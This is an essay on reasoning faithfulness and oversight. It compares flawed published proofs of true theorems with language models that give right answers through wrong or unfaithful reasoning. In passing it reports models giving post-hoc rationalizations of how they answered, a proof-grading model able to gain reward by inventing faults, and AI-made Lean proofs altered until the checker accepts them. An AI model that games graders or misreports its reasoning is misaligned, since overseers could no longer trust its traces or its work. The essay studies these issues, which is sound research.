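# What flawed proofs of true theorems suggest about AI models that answer correctly with wrong reasoning

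## Right results with wrong arguments, in mathematics and in models

A wrong argument can reach a true conclusion. Many true theorems first appeared in mathematics journals with defective proofs. Similarly, researchers who study large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, find that a model sometimes includes a false step in its written reasoning and still gives the right answer. In both cases, someone has to decide how much competence to infer from the right result.

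A well-known case of a true theorem with a flawed proof is Dehn's lemma, which the German mathematician Max Dehn published in 1910. The lemma concerns a disk in a three-dimensional space that may pass through itself in its interior but not at its edge. According to the lemma, some other disk has exactly the same edge and does not cross itself anywhere. Dehn's proof relied on an intricate procedure of cutting surfaces up and pasting them together again, as the historian David Rowe describes in *Max Dehn and Helmut Kneser in 1929*. Almost two decades later Hellmuth Kneser found a gap in the proof, a serious one according to the biography of Dehn in MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics. Christos Papakyriakopoulos found the first correct proof in 1957.

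In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that three language models had written to 79 very hard physics questions. One question asked how fitting a mute to a violin's bridge changes the parameters in a mathematical description of the violin, and in particular whether the last parameter in a certain group goes up or down. That parameter was a resonance frequency, which goes down because the mute adds mass. One model correctly answered "down", but the reason it gave was that the amplitude, a different parameter in the group, decreases.

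### What a proof is for, and how one fails

A mathematical proof derives a statement from accepted ones in steps that a competent reader can check. It justifies belief in the statement, and at its best it also helps people understand why the statement is true. Philosophers disagree about where a proof's value comes from. On the Standard View, a proof is good because somebody could in principle translate it into a formal derivation, in which every line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, reject that account. They think the value lies in the work of defining, refining and checking that surrounds the written proof, and that this work should also give mathematicians confidence that the proof is correct. On their view, even a failed attempt can be valuable, since it may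 contain a good strategy or a technique that is useful elsewhere.

Strictly speaking, an argument with a significant mistake is not a proof, but it is convenient to call it a failed proof. A *broken proof* fails as written because of an error whose repair is not obvious to an expert. This excludes misprints and slips that any specialist corrects while reading. A *repairable proof* is a broken proof that experts can correct without significant new mathematics. The essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota's story that the editors of David Hilbert's collected papers found so many errors that they hired the young Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. The work took her three years, and with one exception she did it without major changes to the theorems. Dehn's proof was not repairable in this sense, because Papakyriakopoulos needed a new technique, his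 "tower construction".

An error in this wide sense may be a false statement or a gap, where the argument moves to a new claim without enough reason for it. The new claim may well be true. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The question was for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works. It found a solution for n = 1, tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that after "careful examination" there were no solutions for any n from 2 upward.

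The missing argument is short. If n is 3 or more, divisibility by 2 forces b, then a, then c to be even. If n is 2, divisibility by 3 forces all three to be multiples of 3. Either way, dividing out the common factor gives a smaller solution, and this can be repeated without end, which is impossible for positive whole numbers. So the model's claim about the equation was true but unsupported. Studies treat such leaps differently. Yeadon and colleagues told their annotators to mark the first false statement, and not to mark a plausible claim merely because its justification was incomplete, while Arcuschin and colleagues specifically looked for such leaps.

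A bad argument can reach a true conclusion. Valid steps from true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and an invalid step removes that guarantee without making the conclusion false. For example, striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is right, but striking out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. Errors can also cancel. In one derivation that Yeadon and colleagues examined, a model put the same wrong factor, equal to either 1 or −1, into two parts of a calculation, and the two copies multiplied to 1.

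A flawed proof can reach a true conclusion, but logic alone gives no reason to expect this often. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* suggests, from anecdotal evidence, that wrong proofs of true theorems far outnumber wrong proofs of false ones. If so, either most of the errors were small, or something besides the written arguments led the mathematicians to true results.

### How a reasoning model comes to its answer

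A language model produces text one token, or small piece of text, at a time, and each new token depends on the question and all the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers. The text before the final answer is its *reasoning trace*, also known as its chain of thought. Because the model takes its own trace as input, the trace can influence the answer, but it isn't guaranteed to. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes how researchers still dispute whether traces count as reasoning. A *flawed trace* has at least one false or unsupported step on which the stated argument depends. Claude's Putnam solution and the violin answer are both examples.

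Training explains much of why flawed traces survive. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how developers trained an early version of the model, R1-Zero, on problems with checkable answers. They told it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. They gave it one reward for a correct answer and another for following this format, but deliberately put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. A training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an *outcome reward*.

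The arithmetic shows what such a reward leaves out. For each question the training program sampled 16 outputs and compared the reward of each with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then made outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, all 16 outputs keep to the format, and four of them are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A right answer gets 1.73 whether its derivation is flawless or contains a blunder. With this method, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

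Sound methods get more answers right in the long run, so outcome reward can favor good reasoning indirectly, but only if the written steps are what gets the answers right. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. They cut each reasoning trace short at successive points and measured how much the model's probability for its final answer changed. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the trace had less influence on the answer after training than before. Influence rose reliably on the tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. But on tasks where the trace had little influence after training, the model learned about as well when trained to answer without one. Larger models on harder problems may behave differently.

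The alternative is *process checking*, judging the steps of an argument as well as its conclusion. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade another model's proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap scored 0. But the grader could also reach the right result with wrong reasoning. It could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score while listing faults that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a further model to check whether the faults were real.

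### Two questions about a right answer

Suppose an *overseer*, the person or system that decides whether to trust, reward or deploy a model's work, has a right answer and a flawed trace. The overseer needs to find out whether the written argument produced the answer, which is a question of origin, and whether the process that actually produced it usually gets such questions right, which is a question of reliability. The two are easy to confuse.

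A trace is *faithful* if it reports the process that actually produced the answer. It need not list every internal computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, ask that it identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the result. A faithful trace can be incorrect, since a student who honestly writes down a bad method has given a faithful account of it. Some authors use the word differently. In the benchmark *GRACE* (2026), for instance, a step is faithful if it keeps to the source text that comes with the question.

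In *post-hoc rationalization*, a model or a mathematician composes an argument to support an answer already fixed by other means. Reading the argument more closely seldom settles whether this happened, so researchers use other methods. They may cut the trace short, as Yu and colleagues did, or train a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects some property from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Using probes, Arcuschin and colleagues found that some models' leanings toward "yes" or "no" on a type of question were partly present before the trace began.

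Luck and tacit reasoning differ in reliability. *Luck* is reaching a right answer by a method that would usually fail on similar questions, like striking out the sixes. *Tacit reasoning* is reliable reasoning that produces the answer but does not appear in the written argument. Whether a method is reliable depends largely on which questions count as similar. A rule that amplitude and frequency fall together might work well for violin mutes and badly for everything else.

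The same answer can involve both rationalization and tacit reasoning, because the first concerns origin and the second concerns reliability. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. One group of features worked much like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, alongside others that did addition. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That description was a rationalization, but the model's actual process was a good way to add.

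A fourth possibility is that the written argument did produce the answer and was sound except in one place. The usual example of a broken proof that gets much right is Alfred Kempe's failed proof of the four-color theorem, whose central idea later mathematicians kept.

| | The process was reliable | The process was unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **The written argument produced the answer** | A sound argument with a local fault | Luck: a bad method that happened to work |
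| **Something else produced the answer** | Tacit reasoning, often with a rationalization on top | A lucky guess, often with a rationalization on top |

Real cases can fit more than one category. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs 5 and 12 as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, a few lines later without comment. That could be a slip in writing down an otherwise sound calculation, or the 13 could have come from a computation that the trace never shows. The violin answer is also ambiguous. Yeadon and colleagues attribute it to luck, which is plausible when the only choices are up and down. But the trace would look the same if the model had internally accounted for the effect of added mass on the frequency and then attached its explanation to the wrong symbol.

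### Where the comparison is weak

A published proof is a finished text for readers, whereas a trace is partly working space, so a fairer comparison would be with a mathematician's scratch paper. A false statement in a trace may do no harm. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 solutions with a right answer and at least one false step. In eight, the model had been exploring or repaired the mistake before concluding. Seven involved side claims that the answer did not need, and another seven contained slips in calculation that left the requested result unchanged. Only two, including the violin example, had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. The side claims and abandoned explorations do not make a trace flawed in the sense defined above, because the stated argument does not depend on them. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of how the steps of a trace build on one another, similarly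 reports that most erroneous steps in DeepSeek-R1's competition-mathematics traces played no part in deriving the final answer.

The origin of an argument also matters less in mathematics than in models. Mathematicians usually believe a theorem before they write up the proof, and nobody expects the article to record how they came to believe it. In that sense a proof is normally post hoc, but this isn't a flaw, because readers can check the proof without knowing its history. Overseers often read a model's trace as evidence of how the model works and what it will do on the next question, and an unfaithful trace can mislead them about this even if every step in it is true.

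Mathematicians also choose which statements to try to prove, and tend to choose ones they already have reason to think true, whereas a model has to answer whatever question it gets. Mathematicians have colleagues, letters and decades to help them find their mistakes, though these work unevenly. Soon after Kneser discovered the gap in Dehn's proof, B. L. van der Waerden remarked in a survey that it had long been known, which Rowe finds curious. A model usually finishes its trace before anyone else has read any of it. Systems that pass drafts between a generator and a checker, as Shao and colleagues do for up to 16 rounds, supply some of this criticism in less time.

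Outsiders may not see the trace at all. OpenAI has kept the raw traces of its reasoning models private since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now do the same, according to Quanta Magazine. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. The company then released a summary of the trace that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A reader who finds a false step in such a summary cannot tell whether it came from the trace or from the rewriting.

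## How often a wrong argument comes with a right result

Nobody keeps a systematic record of how often published proofs fail. The most careful count is in *Errors in Proofs*, by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2019). It uses 84 reviews that the algebraist George Bergman wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which reviews articles already in print. Bergman read the papers closely and found mistakes in many of them. Lamport sorted the reviews by whether they reported an error and whether they reported a wrong result. He counted as an error any false claim, in a theorem or its proof, that the author took to be true, which excludes misprints.

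| | Result correct | Result incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bergman reported an error** | 17 | 11 | 28 |
| **Bergman reported no error** | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| **Total** | 73 | 11 | 84 |

As far as Bergman could tell, 73 of the 84 papers (87%) had correct results, but only 17 of the 28 papers with errors did (61%). An error in a paper is therefore a good reason to trust its theorem less, but most of the flawed papers in this sample still had correct results.

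Of the 73 correct results in the table, 17 (23%) came from a paper with an error in it. Studies of language models usually report this kind of figure, the share of right answers that have bad reasoning behind them. It is easy to confuse with the 61%, which is a different percentage.

The sample is small, and a standard 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 28 runs from about 42% to 76%, so the true share could be below half. All the papers were in Bergman's area, mostly ring theory, though Lamport sees no reason to expect other fields to differ much. The sorting also took some judgment, since it depends on what each author believed. Lamport sorted the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and counted 17 papers with errors both times, but the second time he settled one borderline case so that the totals would match. Two of the 11 false results were false because they relied on other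 papers that Bergman had found to be wrong. Excluding those two raises the share of flawed papers with correct results to 65%.

Other estimates are anecdotal. Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, said that proofs are wrong "half the time". Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, quotes this in the talk *Math Blunders* (2013). It is unclear from the remark how many of the theorems were also wrong. Rota's story about Hilbert's collected papers gives some indication, since only one theorem needed a major change. But Hilbert was one of the best mathematicians of his time, and others had been using these results for decades.

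### Recent audits of published mathematics

*AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, describes an audit of papers on the preprint server arXiv. Gehrunger and four colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol extract each paper's main theorems and look for explicit counterexamples. They then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

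| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| The statement fails literally, but the intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |

Whether a result counts as wrong evidently depends on how strictly one reads it. Of the older papers, 64% contained a theorem that was false as stated, but only 6% had a false central claim that was hard to fix. Gehrunger thinks the newer papers did better because some authors had already run an AI check, though errors in AI-generated arguments may also be harder for a model to spot. The audit checked only for false statements, so a paper with a hopeless proof of a true theorem would pass, and these figures cannot replace Bergman's.

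*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports an automated scan of more than 65,000 papers, with error rates from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in a category for history and overview. The scan flagged seven papers by Leonhard Euler. Such flags need checking. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a similar study of published AI papers, human experts reviewed 316 issues raised by an AI checker and confirmed 263 (83%).

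In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) checked an AI model's findings by hand. The model reported mistakes in five of a few dozen papers, and all five were real. One was in a 2023 paper by Castillo-Ramirez and a former student. Their proof of one theorem misdescribed a set of functions, but the theorem still seems to hold with the right description. Some of the other papers stated theorems that have counterexamples.

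Formalization can settle more, because people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a program checks every step. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) gives formal statements of the main theorems from 50 papers that this leading journal had published since 2020. In seven of the papers, an AI audit found a theorem that is false as stated because an assumption is missing. One of these theorems bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of a logarithm. It fails when the logarithm is zero, and the paper never excludes that case.

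Most of these omissions were trivial, and Browning and colleagues corrected the statements. By October 2, 2026, teams had submitted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50. The other ten may well be true too. These findings suggest that results in a top journal are very reliable once someone has corrected their wording, although the sample overrepresents theorems that are easy to state in Lean. The findings show less about the journal's proofs, because a Lean proof need not follow the published argument.

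The largest formalization so far covers the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a complete Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines. The project's page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that they found a problem in a published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and had to take another route. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) states that the theorem is true although the proof was wrong.

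The same literature also contained many false claims, although the classification itself is correct. Bernstein notes in *Proof errors*, a running list of mistakes in published proofs, that Axiom Math gave counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification.

### Why results survive bad proofs

When mathematicians find a hole in a well-known proof, the theorem usually turns out to be true anyway. Gwern Branwen's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* calls this puzzling, because if a proof is the reason to believe a theorem, then a theorem whose proof fails should be no more likely to be true than any other unproved statement. Perhaps mathematicians know more than they write down, but several other explanations don't require the failed argument or its author to have had any hidden merit.

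One explanation for flawed proofs of true theorems is that people try to prove statements they already have reason to believe. They may have checked examples or special cases, or taken the statement from someone else. Hales cites a report that more than a thousand false proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared between 1908 and 1912 alone. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so all of those false proofs had a true conclusion. The people who wrote them deserve no credit for that, because they took the statement from Fermat.

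A little algebra shows how much the choice of statements matters. Let p be the share of published results that are true, and let e be the share of true results that come with an error. A false result cannot have a correct proof, so all false results come with an error. The share of flawed papers whose results are true is then

pe / (pe + 1 − p)

In Bergman's sample, p is 73/84 and e is 17/73, which gives the 61% again. With the same e, 82% of flawed papers would have true results if 95% of all results were true, but only 35% would if 70% were. The formula doesn't measure how good the flawed arguments were, so a high survival rate may just mean that authors chose their statements well, which is a different skill from proving them.

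How strongly a failed proof counts against a statement also depends on the error rate, e. Nearly everyone who tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem failed, so e was close to 1 and a failed proof was almost no evidence against the theorem. On a routine problem, where a competent author would normally succeed if the statement were true, a failed proof is stronger evidence that the statement is false.

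Lists of famous errors can also overrepresent wrong proofs of true theorems. A failed proof of the four-color theorem is well known partly because the theorem is important and turned out to be true, while few people remember a wrong proof of a minor false claim. People have also had more time to repair old errors. Bernstein complains that Wikipedia's list of incomplete proofs mostly has old examples, and collects newer ones. For some of these, nobody knows whether the theorem is true. In 2007, for example, Semyon Alesker retracted a theorem published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1999 and wrote, "We do not know if Theorem A is true". Such a case can't be counted as a wrong proof of a true theorem or of a false one until someone finds out whether the theorem is true.

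There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Duchin observes in *Failure Modes for Proofs* that mathematicians seem to discover false theorems much more often through counterexamples or impossible consequences than by finding the bad step in the proof. A true theorem has no counterexamples to draw attention to a flaw in its proof, so many such flaws may have gone unnoticed. Nobody has measured either bias, so the proportions in any list of known errors are a poor guide to the proportions in the literature.

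Standards of rigor have also changed. The first proof in Euclid's *Elements* assumes that two circles, each passing through the other's center, must meet. Euclid gave no reason, and Hales notes that the gap remained until Hilbert rebuilt the foundations of geometry at the end of the 19th century. The proof is incomplete by modern standards, but it is not surprising that the result is true. Specialists today also leave out what all their readers know. Browning and colleagues found that authors in some fields rely on unstated conventions, such as which of several definitions of a "solution" they mean. According to *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), Axiom Math's software flagged an assumption that Robert Aumann had stated but never proved in a famous 1976 paper. When the economist Scott Kominers asked colleagues about it, they were not alarmed and presumed that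 Aumann knew this.

### Flawed proofs of false statements

Sometimes the proof is flawed and the theorem is false too. In 1803 Gian Francesco Malfatti considered how to fit three circles inside a triangle so that they cover as much area as possible. He assumed that each circle should touch the other two and two sides of the triangle. In 1930 mathematicians showed that a different arrangement can cover more, and by 1967 they knew that Malfatti's arrangement is never the best one. His assumption looked natural, but a few numerical trials could have exposed the error.

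Hilbert asked whether a certain type of linear differential equation always exists with a prescribed behavior around its singular points, where the equation breaks down. In 1908 Josip Plemelj published a proof that it does, and mathematicians accepted it. Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample 81 years later, in 1989.

In 1933 Wilhelm Grunwald published a wrong proof of a false theorem in number theory, and George Whaples later published a different wrong proof of it. Shianghao Wang found a counterexample in 1948 and published a corrected theorem two years later. A second, separate proof usually makes a statement more credible, but it may add very little if both authors were already convinced that the statement was true.

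The best journals have also published such results. In the 1990s Gaoyong Zhang published a theorem about the four-dimensional cube in the *Annals of Mathematics*. Alexander Koldobsky's work contradicted it, and Zhang then published a second *Annals* paper with the opposite result, as Duchin recounts. The Jacobian conjecture in algebra had several published proofs before a counterexample in 2026 showed it is false in three or more dimensions. Hales also mentions an entire school, the Italian algebraic geometers, whose standards became careless.

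These cases limit what we can conclude from a strong record. Plemelj, Grunwald and Zhang were expert mathematicians who presumably had what seemed like good reasons to believe their theorems, but the theorems were false. Whatever leads mathematicians to true statements without a valid proof is not reliable enough to replace one.

### Flawed reasoning behind models' correct answers

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports much higher rates for language models. Advani collected 10,734 reasoning traces from three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on school mathematics problems, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. The reasoning was flawed in 50% of Mistral's correct answers, 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's. For each model and type of question, the rates ranged from 44%, for Mistral on the mathematics problems,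 to 84%, for Qwen on the questions that combine facts.

To get these figures, AI judges gave each step 1 point if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani counted a trace as flawed if its average was below 0.8. This average doesn't measure whether the argument depends on a false step. If one step in a four-step trace is wrong and the rest are correct, the average is 0.75, so the trace counts as flawed even if the argument didn't need that step. In a ten-step trace, the average would be 0.9, and the trace would count as sound even if the whole argument depended on the wrong step.

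The judges agreed with one another reasonably well on a sample of 500 steps, but AI judges may share biases. The paper's appendix also lists different judges from the main text, and its prompt allows only a yes or no answer on whether the supplied context fully supports a step. A judge following that prompt could reject a true step just because it was not in the context. The result is good evidence that these models often wrote bad reasoning before correct answers, but the exact percentages mean little. All three models are small and long out of date.

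Advani gives an example in which a model calculates 15% of 80. The model multiplies 80 by 0.2, writes the product as 12, and gives 12 as its answer, which is correct. Advani points to the wrong multiplier, 0.2 instead of 0.15. But 80 times 0.2 is 16, so the product is also wrong, and the calculation as written does not lead to the answer. A count of flawed traces would not distinguish this trace from one whose single bad step did produce the answer.

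Right answers with wrong arguments are much less common when the models are stronger and the definition of a flaw is stricter. Among the 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, only two combined a right answer with a substantive failure in the argument. That figure is not directly comparable with Advani's, because the 237 include wrong answers and the annotators did not mark claims that were merely unsupported, but the difference is still too large to ignore. A statement such as "most correct answers have flawed reasoning" means little unless it specifies the model, the task and the definition of a flaw.

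Grading whole proofs avoids some of these problems, because the argument is the answer. Proof scores have risen quickly. On the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think had the best score in July 2025, 65.7%. The company's later system, Aletheia, scored 95.1% without internet access, as graded by human experts. Models with high final-answer scores once wrote much weaker proofs, but on problems like these any such gap must now be small.

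Research mathematics is harder to grade. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems, and within a day it withdrew three because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for research at this level (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). So 14 of the 17 flawed proofs found by then were repairable. But four days is not long to check hundreds of papers, and the easiest errors to find may not be typical. The release also leaves out the model's failures on the rest of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, just as journals leave out the proofs that mathematicians abandon.

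Leech and colleagues add that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, points out. The post also warns that AI-generated Lean code needs tests before anyone relies on it, such as checking that the formal statement means the same as the original theorem. It adds that nobody had yet run these tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

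Even a valid Lean proof of the right theorem may leave the written proof unchecked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, explain that an AI system asked to translate a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If so, Lean's approval is not evidence that the written argument is sound, and readers could have every reason to believe the theorem but still learn it from a flawed proof.

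## Luck, guessing and errors that cancel

The simplest explanation for a right answer with a wrong argument is luck, meaning that the method behind the answer would usually fail on similar questions. An error in the argument doesn't show that the answer was lucky, because some faulty methods nearly always fail and others never do.

### A bad method that sometimes works

Striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is right. One way to judge the method is to try it on every fraction of the same form. Let the numerator have the digits a and b, and the denominator the digits b and c, all from 1 to 9. The fraction is then (10a + b)/(10b + c), and striking out b leaves a/c. Of these fractions, 360 are proper, meaning less than 1. The method works when

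(10a + b)/(10b + c) = a/c

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

c = 10ab/(9a + b)

For a = 1 and b = 6, c must be 60/15 = 4. So the method works for 16/64 and fails for the eight other fractions from 16/61 to 16/69. For most choices of a and b, the formula doesn't give a whole number. Only four of the 360 fractions satisfy it: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The method succeeds about 1% of the time, so a pupil who uses it to simplify 16/64 correctly is lucky.

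This verdict depends on the pupil's exact method. A pupil who strikes out a final zero from both numbers, as in 30/70, has a method that always works, because it divides both by ten. A pupil who strikes out the sixes and then checks the result by multiplying (16 × 4 = 64 × 1) also has a sound method, provided the pupil tries something else when the check fails. All three pupils strike out matching digits, so an examiner needs to know what each would do with other fractions. Researchers can test a model in the same way by changing the details of a problem.

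### Luck when the answer could not have been false

People often explain luck by saying that things could easily have gone differently. Someone who correctly guesses that a coin will land heads is lucky because it could have landed tails. But a theorem could not have been false, so this explanation seems to imply that nobody can be right about a theorem by luck.

Philosophers have met the same problem in the theory of knowledge. Many of them hold that a person knows something only if the belief is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, object that this makes knowledge of mathematics too easy. In their example, Sam reads on a broken calculator that 131,071 is prime. Because the number could not have failed to be prime, Sam's belief is automatically safe, but Sam clearly doesn't know that the number is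 prime.

Pritchard (2012) gives a well-known reply in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*. In the example, a person called Mathema multiplies 12 by 13 on a broken calculator that displays random numbers, and it happens to display 156. The product had to be 156, but the calculator could easily have displayed another number, and Mathema would have believed that instead. According to Pritchard, a belief is safe only if the same basis would not easily have led the person to any false belief, including one about a different statement. Mathema was lucky by this test, and so was the pupil who struck out the sixes.

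Zhao (2021), in *Knowledge from Falsehood, Ignorance of Necessary Truths, and Safety*, objects that the wider test excludes too much. Suppose Angela's speedometer shows 79 miles per hour when she is driving at 74, and that it is never wrong by more than 5. She sees a speed limit of 60 and concludes that she is driving faster than that. Intuitively she knows this, although she inferred it from the false belief that she is driving at 79. But she could easily have concluded from the same belief that she was driving above 75, which is false. Pritchard's test therefore counts her belief that she is driving above 60 as unsafe.

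The objection matters for flawed proofs because the conclusion may need much less than the false step claims. If a proof wrongly states that a quantity is below 1.9 when it is 2.1, but then uses only the fact that it is below 10, it would be odd to call its true conclusion lucky.

One way around the difficulty is to ask how often a method fails instead of requiring that it never fail. With a true speed of 74 and a reading of 79, Angela is wrong only about limits between those two numbers, which means only a limit of 75 if limits are multiples of five. Her method is reliable for nearly every limit she might meet, whereas Mathema's calculator would give the wrong answer for nearly every product.

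This still leaves open which questions count as similar, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. In *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, Zhao discusses an example in which Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar how a game ended. The customers are reliable about who won or whether there was a draw, but often wrong about the score. Mia's method is reliable if we describe it as asking customers for the outcome, but less reliable if we describe it as asking them about the game. Zhao thinks no existing way of choosing the relevant beliefs gives the right verdict in every case. In *Knowledge, Modal Robustness, and Mathematical Platonism*, Gaultier (2025) argues that no condition about what could easily have happened is enough to rule out luck in mathematical beliefs.

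An overseer needs to specify which further questions a model will face, because the same model may be reliable on one set of questions and lucky on another. The overseer can do this without settling what knowledge is.

### Errors that always cancel

Two errors can cancel and leave a correct answer. Whether this is luck depends on why they cancel. A famous example comes from *The Analyst* (1734), the Irish philosopher George Berkeley's attack on the reasoning behind calculus. Mathematicians of the time calculated with infinitely small quantities, which they treated as real in one line and discarded in another. Berkeley argued that they reached true results through a "twofold mistake".

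Berkeley's example was the tangent to a parabola, the straight line that touches the curve at one point. Take the parabola y² = px, where p is a fixed positive number. Move a small distance dx to the right, and let dy be the amount by which the curve rises. The new point is also on the curve, so

(y + dy)² = p(x + dx)

Subtracting y² = px leaves

2y dy + dy² = p dx

The Greek geometer Apollonius had already found how to draw this tangent, and in modern terms its slope is p/2y. Over the distance dx, the tangent therefore rises by p dx/2y. Dividing the last equation by 2y gives

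rise of the tangent = p dx/2y = dy + dy²/2y

So the tangent rises more than the curve by exactly dy²/2y. According to Berkeley, mathematicians made two mistakes. They treated the curve as straight over the small distance, so they took the tangent's rise to be dy, which is too small by dy²/2y. They also used a rule that drops dy² from the equation, so they took dy to be p dx/2y, which is too large by dy²/2y. These errors cancel, so the slope they got, p/2y, is exactly right.

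A large step makes the errors visible. When p = 4, the true slope at the point (1, 2) is 1. If dx is 1.25, the curve rises from 2 to 3, so dy is 1, while the tangent rises by 1.25.

| Mistakes made | Calculation of the slope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only treating the curve as straight | 1/1.25 | 0.8 |
| Only dropping dy² | (1.25 + 0.25)/1.25 | 1.2 |
| Both | 1.25/1.25 | 1 |

The errors cancel at every point of the parabola and for every size of step, because both equal the difference between the tangent's rise and the curve's rise, and one is subtracted while the other is added. The same is true for other smooth curves. The mathematicians therefore had a reliable method and were not just lucky, but in Berkeley's view they could not explain it, which is why he wrote that they "arrive at Truth, but not at Science".

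The web page *George Berkeley* disputes that there were two mistakes. It argues that Berkeley misunderstood the procedure, which discards the small quantity at the end without assuming that it is zero, much as later mathematicians took limits. The page also calls Berkeley's explanation circular, because it relies on Apollonius's tangent. Berkeley needed that result to show that the errors were equal. His argument explains why calculus gives the right answer for a curve whose tangent was already known, but gives no reason to trust the method on a new curve.

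Other errors cancel only by chance. In an example from Zhao, Tom asks his colleague Jerry whether a sushi restaurant is open. Jerry checks an out-of-date online map that always lists it as open. He dislikes sushi, so he lies and tells Tom it is closed. The restaurant is in fact closed, so Tom's belief is true. If it had been open, the same map and the same lie would have misled him.

The physics derivation in which a model used the same wrong factor of 1 or −1 twice is closer to Berkeley's example. The error would cancel in any calculation that used the factor twice, but could reverse the sign if the factor were used only once. An overseer who knew only that two errors had canceled would not know whether to expect the next answer to be right.

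Something other than a person's ability may also make them reliably successful. Pritchard imagines Temp, who reads a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random, while a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room's temperature to match it. Temp's beliefs are always true, so Pritchard doesn't count them as lucky, but he denies that they are knowledge because Temp's ability plays no part in making them true. Calculus needed no such helper, since its rules led to the right slope. A list of Temp's correct readings would look the same as a list from a working thermometer, but it would stop being a good guide to later readings once the helper left.

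### Why guesses matter more on hard questions

A model that can't solve a question usually still gives an answer, and some of those answers are right. Let s be the share of questions that the model really solves, and g the chance that a guess succeeds on one of the others. If the model guesses whenever it can't solve a question, the share of its right answers that are guesses is

g(1 − s) / (s + g(1 − s))

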